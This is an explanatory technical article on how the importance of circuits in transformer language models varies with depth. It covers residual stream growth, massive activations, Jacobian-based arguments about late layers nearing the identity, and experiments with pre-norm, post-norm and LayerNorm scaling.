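# How the importance of circuits varies with depth in transformer language models

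## What a circuit is, and what it means for one to be important

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant design beneath assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model processes text through a stack of layers, one after the other. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the stack carry out which computation. A circuit is their term for a connected set of parts that together do one identifiable job.

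Published answers differ on whether circuits in early layers matter more than circuits in late layers. Much of the difference arises because experiments measure importance in different ways.

### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) gives the sizes for the largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied heavily. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each token of the text becomes a vector of 1,600 numbers, called its embedding. The vector then passes through 48 layers, which change the numbers but not how many there are. Finally, a matrix multiplication called the unembedding converts the vector into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

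These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Adding 1.0 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information between tokens. For each token, a head weights that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. Later tokens get no weight, so information flows only from left to right. The other sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), processes each token's vector separately. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

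The residual stream is the vector that the model carries for each token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through it. A sublayer "reads" the stream by taking it as input and "writes" to it by adding its output. What a sublayer writes stays in the stream unless a later sublayer cancels it.

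In the common pre-norm design, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) set out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ makes two writes:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The added term in the first line is the attention write, and the one in the second is the MLP write. Norm rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before the sublayer reads it. The stream itself is not rescaled, which is one reason it tends to grow with depth.

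Under these equations, $h_l$ is the sum of the embedding and everything written by the layers before $l$. Layer 10 therefore cannot use anything that layer 30 computes in the same pass, at this token or any other. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the text, when a token the model has produced enters the first layer as new input. Csordás and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, gets around the one-way order of the layers in this way.

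### Circuits, and why they span layers

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of a circuit. The paper treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as the layer 5 MLP or head 10 of layer 6, and whose edges are the direct causal paths between them. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these nodes and edges. It is a faithful explanation of a task if ablating everything outside it leaves the model's behavior on that task unchanged.

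Ablating a component means removing its output (setting it to zero), or replacing it with the component's average output or its output on a different prompt, and seeing what changes. Skipping a layer means removing both of its writes, so that the stream passes through the layer unchanged.

The best-known circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose that a text has mentioned Harry Potter once and has just reached "Harry" again. When the model processed "Potter" the first time, the previous-token head added to the residual stream there the information that the token before it was "Harry". The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to attend from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and copy it, which raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, as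 expected, since the induction head needs the previous-token head's output. The previous-token head therefore contributes to a prediction made at a greater depth and at a later token, possibly hundreds of tokens further on.

A computation whose steps depend on one another has to spread across layers, so a circuit usually has no single depth. Each layer also holds small pieces of many circuits. Skipping a layer damages all of them, along with anything else the layer does, whereas ablating one circuit affects a few components in each of several layers. The importance of a layer is therefore a different quantity from the importance of a circuit. Experiments on large models often skip or measure whole layers, which requires no knowledge of the circuits inside them, so their results are only indirect evidence about circuits.

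The definition of a circuit also has weaknesses. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* objects that it assumes the model performs the task by a single mechanism, and that the standard procedure will not reveal whether the model handles different examples in different ways. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits found by one common search method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. A claim such as "the circuit for this task lies in the middle layers" therefore depends partly on the prompts used.

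### Four senses of importance

The narrowest sense is the direct effect on the current prediction: how much a write changes the output by itself, with every later layer's write kept at its original value. This is easy to compute because the final residual stream is a sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that the logits are then a sum too, provided that one treats the last normalisation as a constant. For a vocabulary token $i$,

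$$\text{logit}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(h_0 + \sum_{l}(a_l + m_l)\Big)\cdot u_i$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the attention and MLP writes of layer $l$ at the last token, $u_i$ is the unembedding vector for token $i$, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final stream. Each write contributes its own term to the sum, and that term is in essence its direct effect. Only writes at the last token have one, since a write at any other token must pass through an attention head to reach the prediction.

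*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gave the model a sentence that states the year a war began and stops after "17", the first two digits of the year it ended. A sensible continuation makes the end year later than the start year. The paper replaced what the layer 10 MLP sends to the logits with what it would have sent had the war begun in 1701, but left what the MLP sends to layer 11 unchanged, so any change in the prediction was a direct effect of the MLP.

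Total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when later layers can change in response. It can differ greatly from the direct effect, even though the residual stream is only a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing one term of the sum also changes later terms, through the non-linear functions inside the later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues tested on factual prompts, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the effect of very late layers was almost entirely direct.

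Importance can also be measured by how much later layers use a write, rather than by its effect on the output. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer and measure how much each later layer's write changes, as a fraction of its original size. A high score means that the later layer's work depends on the skipped layer. The prediction may not depend on it, though, because the later write may change in ways that barely affect the logits.

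The fourth sense is use at later tokens, or the future-token effect. The same researchers isolate it by skipping a layer only up to some position in the text and measuring the effect only after that position. The previous-token head matters to the induction circuit only through this kind of effect. Any use at a later token is also a use by a later layer, because the information has to travel through a later layer's attention. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that what the final layer's MLP writes at earlier tokens cannot influence the last token through attention, since no attention sublayer follows it.

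Researchers who give a component one score for a whole text blur these distinctions. A connection that pushes the answer up at one token and down at another can be missed because its scores cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the connections inside a small GPT-2 model twice, first by the sum of their signed scores over all token positions and then by the sum of the absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with only 3.9% for lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

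The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate depth, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. It doesn't directly measure any of the four. nostalgebraist, who introduced it, warned that it reveals only part of what the activations contain. Information written for a later layer or token may not show up in the lens, however much depends on it.

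### An example with three writes

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 2.0, all of which comes from three writes at the last token. An early layer writes A, which adds 0.2. A middle layer reads A and writes M, which adds 1.0 but would add nothing without A. The last layer writes B, which adds 0.8 and doesn't depend on A or M.

| Write | Position | Direct effect | Loss when one deletes it |
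|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| M | middle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | last | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The early write, A, ranks last by direct effect (M, B, A) and first by deletion (A, M, B). Both columns are correct. The deletion effects sum to 3.0 although the logit is 2.0, because deleting either A or M removes M's contribution of 1.0, so it is counted twice. Deletion effects are therefore not shares of a whole, and adding them up over layers would not give the fraction of the model's work that happens in the first half.

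A and M form a small circuit. Deleting both lowers performance by 1.2, the same as deleting A alone and less than the 2.2 sum of their separate losses. Deleting B and keeping only A and M leaves 1.2 of the original 2.0. Haklay and colleagues measure faithfulness as the ratio of the circuit's performance to the full model's, which here is 0.6. The circuit therefore contributes 1.2 by either test. Its early part, A, accounts for 0.2 of that when measured by direct effect and all of it when measured by deletion.

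Only A is important in the third sense, because nothing reads M or B. The table does not measure importance in the fourth sense. If an attention head at some later token also read A and used it to add 0.5 to the correct logit there, A would matter more to the model, but every number in the table would stay the same.

In real models, later components may partly make up for a missing write. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means that deleting a write can do less damage than its direct effect would suggest. The final normalisation contributes to this because removing a write changes the size of the stream, and the rescaling then changes how much the remaining writes count. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling can offset around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, but it describes self-repair as noisy and hard to sum up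 in one number.

### Two opposed expectations

Early circuits may be more important because more layers can build on what they write. In a 48-layer model, 47 later layers can use what the first layer writes, one can use what the 47th layer writes, and none can use what the last layer writes. An early write can also reach later tokens through many attention sublayers. If later layers make much use of early writes in these ways, early circuits should have large total effects even where their direct effects are small, as with A.

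Later components don't necessarily read what earlier ones write to the residual stream. The stream has many dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that components can easily write to separate parts of it and never interact. When they measured the connections between heads in a two-layer model, they found that most heads took part in no substantial composition.

The opposite expectation is that late circuits matter more because they act directly on the output. Any change in the logits must come through the direct effect of something written to the residual stream. A late layer can base what it writes on the results of almost all the model's layers, and few layers remain to cancel it. Early writes also reach the output directly, since they stay in the stream, but the layers that make them have far fewer earlier results to use.

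The same two-layer model provides some support for this. Elhage and colleagues measured how much each layer's heads contributed to prediction accuracy and concluded that they should concentrate on the second-layer heads. However, they froze the attention patterns for that measurement, so it left out the first-layer head's role in directing the induction heads to the right token.

Both expectations could be true, since the first could hold for total effect and for use by later layers and tokens while the second holds for direct effect. The first is doubtful if skipping an early layer barely changes what later layers write, and the second is doubtful if what late layers write barely changes the logits.

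## Measurements of how activations grow with depth

The simplest way to compare early and late layers is to measure the size of the vectors they add to the residual stream, which requires no ablation. One runs the model on some text and records the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of each layer's output and of the residual stream that receives it. A layer's relative contribution is the first norm divided by the second.

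In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, but this growth alone doesn't establish that either early or late layers have less influence. Some researchers conclude that late layers have less influence because an output of a given size makes up a smaller part of the stream when a later layer adds it. But growth also shrinks the share of the stream that came from early layers, which seems to suggest that early circuits matter less.

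### Growth in GPT-2 XL and other models

In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. The rate is nearly constant, so the norm grows exponentially, by a factor of $1.045^{36}$, or about 4.9, over those 36 layers. These figures exclude the first token and come from a few dozen prompts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training data.

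The norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers in other open models, including those in Meta's OPT series. In the smallest GPT-2 models, it grows faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, the norm falls over part of the later layers.

Later work has found the same general pattern. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that activations grow near-exponentially with depth in pre-norm models. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained for the study, the deeper layers came to receive input vectors with larger norms than the early layers did.

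The first token's norm changes with depth differently from the norms of other tokens. In the GPT-2 XL measurements, where the first token is a special marker and not a word, its norm rises sharply in the earliest layers, levels off, and then falls near the end. Padding tokens, which fill unused positions when texts differ in length, follow a similar curve.

### How direction affects growth

The amount by which a write lengthens the stream depends on its direction as well as its size. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a write has relative contribution $r$ and cosine $c$ with the stream, and lengthens the stream by a fraction $g$, then

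$$(1+g)^2 = 1 + 2rc + r^2$$

For growth of 4.5%, this gives the following.

| Cosine with the stream | Relative contribution needed | Angle by which the stream turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9° |
| 0 | 30% | 17° |
| −0.2 | 56% | 32° |

A fully aligned write lengthens the stream more than any other write of the same size, but it doesn't change the stream's direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes this point about the aligned part of any write. In a pre-norm model, Norm removes the stream's length before the next sublayer reads it, so the aligned part gives later sublayers nothing new to read. The writes in GPT-2 XL lie between the first and third rows, because orthogonal writes of the same size would produce much less growth than the model shows, and fully aligned ones much more.

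Some growth would occur even if no write were aligned with the stream. Franke and colleagues consider a stream that is the sum of $L$ independent random writes $h_l$, each of norm 1. Such vectors are orthogonal on average, so their squared norms add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l\Big\|^2\Big] = L$$

The norm of the stream after $L$ writes is then about $\sqrt{L}$, so the relative contribution of another write of norm 1 is $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is 1/2 after 4 writes and 1/8 after 64. An untrained model should behave roughly like this because, as Csordás and colleagues note, the outputs of its sublayers all have the same expected norm. The stream would not grow if the writes consistently pointed against it, but Figliolia and Millidge consider this unlikely in so many dimensions.

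The norm of the residual stream grows faster in GPT-2 XL than the square-root rule predicts. Between the 5th write and the 41st, the predicted increase is a factor of $\sqrt{41/5}$, or 2.9, but the actual factor is 4.9. This is partly because the trained model's later layers write longer vectors. Its MLP writes grow at about the same rate as the stream, and so do its attention writes until around layer 30, when they start to grow more slowly than the stream.

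Franke and colleagues argue that later layers need to write longer vectors to remain effective, because overwriting a stream of norm $\sqrt{L}$ takes a vector of about that norm. But not every layer can be writing vectors that long. If each one wrote an orthogonal vector as long as the stream, the squared norm would double at every layer, and the norm would grow by 41%.

### Whether the growth comes from the weights

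Because of Norm, a longer stream does not by itself make the next layer's output longer. Later layers may produce longer outputs because they have larger weights, or because the direction of the stream carries some property that Norm preserves and that lengthens the output, such as the number of features present. Giving the layers inputs that are unrelated to depth can distinguish these explanations. If later layers still produce longer outputs, the growth must come from the layers themselves.

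For attention, the relevant weights are the value-output matrices. Each of the 25 heads in a GPT-2 XL layer has one, which determines what the head writes once it has attended to a token. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, indicates how long its output will be for a random input of standard size. These norms rise roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention writes. That supports the first possibility, but applying all 25 matrices in a layer to a random vector and adding the results gives a vector about five times as long as the real attention write. The gap could arise because the calculation ignores which tokens the heads attend to, or because real residual streams may differ from random vectors in ways that matter.

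One can test the MLPs more directly by feeding them random vectors and measuring their outputs. From layer 30 to layer 43, these outputs grow exponentially at the same rate as the MLPs' outputs on real inputs. They are also much longer than the outputs on real inputs, because random vectors activate about four times as many of the MLP's neurons.

It is still unclear which part of the MLP produces the growth. None of its weight matrices or biases has a norm that rises at the right rate. The proportion of active neurons rises exponentially with depth for both real and random inputs, but only between layer 5 and about layer 20, so it can't explain the growth from layer 30 onward.

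The growth may also come from normalisation. After rescaling the stream, Norm multiplies each dimension by a learned number called a gain, and larger gains generally lead to larger writes. Most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Csordás and colleagues expect to hold back growth in the later layers' writes. Many runs exempt the gains, so the gains can grow without that penalty. Franke and colleagues think gains are the likely source of the large outputs in their own model.

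Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found gains that vary systematically with depth in 16 pretrained models from nine families. In Llama-2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises at almost every layer, and about 99% of the dimensions follow the same curve. Across the models, the pattern is weaker for the gains before attention. This correlation between gains and depth does not prove that the gains cause activations to grow. The GPT-2 XL analysis cannot show whether they do, because it merges each gain with the weights that come after it.

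### Why a model might learn to grow the stream

If larger weights incur a penalty, the growth probably has some use. One plausible use is getting rid of old information. Sublayers can only add to the residual stream, so deleting a vector requires adding its exact negative, and a pre-norm layer lacks the information to do this.

Suppose one token's residual stream has norm 100 and contains an old component of norm 5. Another token's stream points in the same direction but has norm 200, so its old component has norm 10. Normalisation makes the two streams identical, so the MLP writes the same vector to both. If that vector subtracts 5 from the old component, it deletes the whole component at the first token but only half of it at the second. Figliolia and Millidge observe more generally that a pre-norm layer can fit its writes to the norm of the stream only on average across tokens.

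A model can outweigh an old component of the residual stream much more easily than it can cancel it. If each layer writes slightly longer vectors than the one before, older writes become smaller relative to newer ones, and no layer needs information about the stream's norm. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of norm 5 into a stream of norm 100, so the write's norm is 5% of the stream's. If the stream's norm then grows by 5% per layer, after 30 layers it is $100 \times 1.05^{30}$, or about 432, and the early write's norm is about 1.2% of that.

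The behaviour of the first token is consistent with this account. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its stream is the same in every text that starts with the same marker. Training can therefore fix the exact length of what needs cancelling, which may be why this token's norm falls again in late layers. The EleutherAI models fit the account less well, because their layers would have to predict the length of ordinary streams from direction alone, which is possible but seems difficult.

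The whole account remains a guess, because the measurements show how the writes grow but do not test what purpose the growth serves. It may also matter that a large stream has little downside when the model computes a prediction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's size as "close to free in the forward direction". Size does have consequences in the backward direction, when training passes corrections back through the layers.

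### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Growth in the stream reduces the relative contribution of late layers only if their writes grow more slowly. Csordás and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and more recent Meta model, on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The norm of the stream rises quickly with depth, while the norms of the writes rise more slowly. The average relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and increases again only in the last few layers.

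They also measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream before the addition. They interpret a negative cosine as the layer erasing something in the stream, a cosine of zero as adding something new, and a positive cosine as strengthening what is already there. The cosine is close to zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch after it, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive near the middle, at about the depth where the relative contribution drops.

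The negative cosines suggest that layers in the first half of Llama write against the stream, so at least partial cancellation must be feasible. This somewhat weakens the idea that layers outweigh old information because they cannot cancel it. These layers must also write long vectors, because the stream grows with depth and a write with a negative cosine $c$ lengthens it only if the write's relative contribution is greater than $2|c|$.

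The change in the cosine's sign has little effect on how far a write turns the stream. A write 20% as long as the stream turns it by about 11° if the cosine between them is −0.3 and by about 10° if it is 0.3. The sign has more effect on the stream's length, which falls by 4% in the first case and rises by 8% in the second. If late layers in Llama turn the stream less than early ones, this is mainly because their writes are small relative to the stream.

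Csordás and colleagues note two caveats about the cosines. First, models probably store features in superposition, representing more features than the stream has dimensions, in directions that partly overlap. A new feature can then have a nonzero cosine with the stream just because it overlaps with features already there. Second, a layer may change old features and write new ones at the same time, and the cosine doesn't show the new ones. For example, if a layer writes a component of norm 3 directly opposite to the stream and a new, orthogonal component of norm 4, the cosine is −0.6, which looks like erasing even though the larger component is new.

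A related measure, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at one layer and at the next, is often close to 1 in these models. A layer can still change the stream noticeably when the cosine is this high, because adding an orthogonal vector with 20% of the stream's norm leaves a cosine of 0.98.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show the same drop near the middle. Results for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models are more mixed. The relative contribution of the later layers is steadier in the 8B and particularly the 14B model than in Llama, and in the 32B model the early layers contribute less than the late ones. All of these models use the pre-norm design, so it cannot be the only cause of Llama's drop. The cosines, however, follow a similar pattern in every model the researchers measured.

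### Very large activations at the first token

Averages over tokens can misrepresent how activations grow with depth, because a few tokens have residual streams with far larger norms than the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest entry in a middle-layer residual stream of Llama-2 7B had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The model has at most four of these values, which they call massive activations, in a text. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions.

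The position of massive activations varies between models. In Llama-2 13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), they occur at the special start marker if the text begins with one, and otherwise at the first delimiter, such as a full stop.

Massive activations appear abruptly, whereas ordinary norms grow gradually. In Llama-2 7B they appear in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to one layer in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B, that layer's MLP and the normalisation just before the MLP together enlarge the first token's vector. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured six models and found that the first token's norm jumps by a factor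 of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and at some layer the first token's residual stream has norm 10,000 while the other 99 have norm 10. The mean norm is about 110, and the first token accounts for 91% of it. If the other 99 norms then grow fivefold while the first stays constant, the mean rises only to about 150, so a plot of the mean would show growth of 36%.

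Averaging relative contributions instead of norms largely solves this problem in the middle layers but creates another at the layer where the massive activation appears. If the write at the first token is 1,000 times as long as the stream there, and the other writes are 20% as long as theirs, the mean relative contribution is about 10, fifty times the value for an ordinary token. The GPT-2 XL figures avoid both problems by leaving out the first token. For Llama-2 7B, one would also have to leave out the first full stop or line break.

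Measures that treat all tokens together as one matrix are distorted even more. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's stream and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues implies that at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared norm lies along a single direction. In the example above, this is more than 99.99%, whatever the other 99 tokens contain. Researchers have observed that middle-layer representations seem highly compressed, with most of their variation in a few directions. Massive activations can produce that appearance. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP of Llama 3 8B writes to the first token, that token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the others' and the compression did not appear.

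### What the size of a write implies about its importance

Llama-2 7B needs its massive activations, but their exact values for each text seem to matter little. Sun and colleagues set the model's four largest activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, went to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four median-sized activations did no damage. But when the researchers replaced the massive activations with their averages over other texts, accuracy hardly changed.

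The model therefore depends on these values, although they carry almost no information about the input text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they function as constant biases, and found that later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them. An early MLP write thus has a very large total effect, partly through attention at later tokens, but supplies no fact or intermediate result. Its measured importance in an ablation study depends on whether the write is replaced with zeros or with its average value.

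For ordinary tokens, growth makes early writes fainter to later layers, as in the example where a write fell from 5% of the stream to 1.2%. But a later layer's response also depends on its weights. A neuron reads the stream along a particular direction. If its weights along the direction of the early write are 4.3 times as large, the write affects the neuron as much as it did before the stream grew, but the neuron also amplifies anything else that other layers have written in that direction. An early write can therefore remain easy to read at any depth if few other layers use its direction, and a middle layer could also copy it at a larger size. Testing whether later layers lose access to early writes requires an intervention, such as hiding all but the most recent writes from each layer.

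Relative contribution is also a poor measure of a late write's direct effect. Since the final normalisation scales all writes alike, the direct effect on a token's logit depends on the write's absolute size and how well it aligns with that token's unembedding vector. If the stream has norm 100 at layer 5 and grows at GPT-2 XL's rate, it reaches 488 at layer 41. A relative contribution of 20% at layer 5 is then a write of norm 20, while one of 10% at layer 41 is a write of norm 49. If both align equally well with the unembedding vector, the later write has 2.4 times the direct effect. So the low relative contributions in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are compatible with large direct effects on the current prediction.

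Measurements of activation growth are better evidence that late layers do little to change what subsequent layers read, because that change depends on the length of the residual stream at that point. But a small write can still matter if a later layer is sensitive to its direction. *SiameseNorm* describes the problem as "dilution", in which later layers have to learn ever larger outputs to keep a meaningful relative contribution, and often fail to. Franke and colleagues likewise associate growth with the "curse of depth", the weak contribution of late layers in pre-norm models.

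Srivastava and Kanan dispute that growth is itself a fault. They trained models with learned, depth-dependent factors that scale down each layer's input and scale up its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the residual stream was between 4 and 100 times that of the standard design. These models predicted text better than standard pre-norm models at every size in the main comparison, from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Large activations are evidently compatible with good performance, but the design changes both the inputs and the outputs of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of larger activations.

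## Theory and training experiments on why late layers may do less

Measurements of trained models can show that the residual stream grows and that late layers add relatively little, but not whether one causes the other. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the growth causes late layers to add little, and that it comes from the pre-norm design. Researchers can test this by, for example, training two models that differ only in their normalisation and comparing what the late layers do.

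### Why growth may push late layers towards the identity

The argument concerns a layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each dimension of the layer's output responds to a small change in each dimension of its input. If the Jacobian is the identity matrix, a small change passes through the layer unaltered, so it doesn't affect what the layer adds to the residual stream.

A pre-norm sublayer outputs $y = x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, where $f$ is the attention or MLP computation. In the simplest case, Norm divides $x$ by $\sigma$, the root-mean-square size of its entries, and any learned gain counts as part of $f$. The chain rule then gives

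$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma}\, J_f \left(I - \hat x \hat x^{\top}\right)$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and $\hat x$ is the unit vector along $x$. The bracket discards any change along $x$, since Norm hides the length of the stream. The factor $1/\sigma$ appears because the same change makes less difference to a larger stream. If $\sigma$ doubles, a change in $x$ alters the normalised copy half as much.

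Suppose that the attention sublayer's $f$ amplifies small changes by at most $a$, and the MLP's by at most $m$. Treating $\sigma$ as equal for both, the layer as a whole amplifies a change by at most $(1+a/\sigma)(1+m/\sigma)$. With $A = a+m$ and $B = am$, the bound for the whole stack is the product over its layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

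If the variance $\sigma_l^2$ grows as $e^l$, then $\sigma_l = e^{l/2}$. Because $1+z \le e^z$, the product is at most $e$ raised to the sum over layers of $Ae^{-l/2} + Be^{-l}$. Both parts are geometric series, with sums of at most about $1.54A$ and $0.58B$, so the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the model has. With $A = 1$, the term $A/\sigma_l$ is 0.61 at layer 1, 0.08 at layer 5 and 0.007 at layer 10, so nearly all of the bound comes from the first few layers.

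Sun, Song and colleagues conclude that the deep layers of such a model are close to the identity. The shrinking of the individual terms supports this better than the bounded product does. A bounded product isn't enough by itself, because a chain of rotations also has norm 1, yet each rotation changes almost every vector. The researchers also plotted the Jacobians of Llama-2 7B, which look more like the identity in deeper layers.

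A layer whose Jacobian is exactly the identity can still be useful. For example, a layer that adds the same vector to every token has an identity Jacobian, but that vector may directly affect the logits or serve as a bias. However, such a layer can't act as a circuit step that depends on earlier steps.

### Where the argument fails

The derivation treats $A$ and $B$ as the same at every depth. To justify this, it assumes that all weights are independent random numbers with the same spread in each layer, and that attention is nearly uniform over tokens. These assumptions are reasonable for a newly initialized model but not for a trained one.

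They also conflict with exponential growth. If all layers have weights of the same size, they write vectors of about the same size, because Norm standardizes the size of their inputs. A write of size $w$ can raise $\sigma$ by at most $w$, so $\sigma$ grows at most linearly with depth and the variance at most quadratically. Exponential growth requires writes that grow in proportion to the stream. Layers normally produce longer writes through larger weights or gains, which also make $A$ larger. If $A$ grows in step with $\sigma$, then $A/\sigma_l$ stays at a constant $c$, no layer approaches the identity, and the bound on the product is at least $(1+c)^{L-1}$, which grows without limit as $L$ increases. The exception is a layer whose writes are long but hardly depend on what it reads, because its $A$ can stay small.

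A weaker version of the argument survives. With equal-sized, unrelated writes, $\sigma_l$ grows as $\sqrt{l}$, so $A/\sigma_l$ falls by half between layer 16 and layer 64. Late layers then approach the identity slowly, although the bound on the product grows without limit. (The paper describes this growth as linear in $L$, but its proof uses $l$ where $\sqrt{l}$ belongs.)

So the argument applies where writes grow more slowly than the residual stream, as in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. It applies little to the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, whose writes grow about as fast as the stream.

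### Changing the normalisation

The most direct test is to change where Norm acts. In the post-norm design of the original transformer, Norm rescales the stream itself after each addition, so the stream can't grow. Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where Norm acts. Removing almost any layer after the first did little harm in the pre-norm model, while in the post-norm model removing early layers did little harm and removing late layers did more. At this size, the placement of Norm evidently affects which layers have large total effects.

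The researchers could not test the contrast in larger models because their post-norm runs failed at 250 million parameters and above. *Peri-LN* (2025) cites findings that post-norm can make gradients (the corrections that training passes back through the layers) vanish or explode in deep models. Pre-norm keeps gradients more stable early in training.

Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm scaling as a remedy. It keeps the pre-norm design but multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, so the input is half its usual size at layer 4 and an eighth at layer 64. At the start of training, late layers therefore add smaller vectors to the residual stream, which slows its growth. In the 130M model, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 without the scaling and about 25 with it.

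The scaled models had the lower perplexity in every comparison.

| Model | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| Llama-style 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| Llama-style 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| Llama-style 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the scaling reduced the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, or perplexity from about 14.7 to 12.2. Removing late layers also did more damage in the 130-million-parameter model with the scaling than in the one without it, so the late layers had larger total effects.

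It is less clear that the gains come from moving late layers away from the identity. The scaling makes the stream smaller, which increases a late layer's response to its input, but it also shrinks the values passed to the layer, which reduces that response. The term in the Jacobian becomes $A/(\sqrt{l}\,\sigma_l)$. At layer 12, the last in the 130M model, the variances above give roughly $0.076A$ without the scaling and $0.058A$ with it. If the weights were equally large, the scaled layer would be slightly closer to the identity. The paper's theorem that scaling removes the limit on the product also doesn't follow from its proof, because the last expression there tends to a constant.

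Layer $l$ can also cancel the factor $1/\sqrt{l}$ by learning gains $\sqrt{l}$ times as large, so the scaled and unscaled designs can compute exactly the same functions. Any benefit must therefore come from how the scaling affects training. The training setup does seem to matter, since the 250M model's perplexity rose from 20.35 to 20.79 when the researchers combined the scaling with a common method of shrinking the initial weights.

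### A test on larger models

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) included LayerNorm scaling in a comparison of models with 360 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The scaling lowered the loss slightly at the smaller size, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not at the larger one, where the loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without it.

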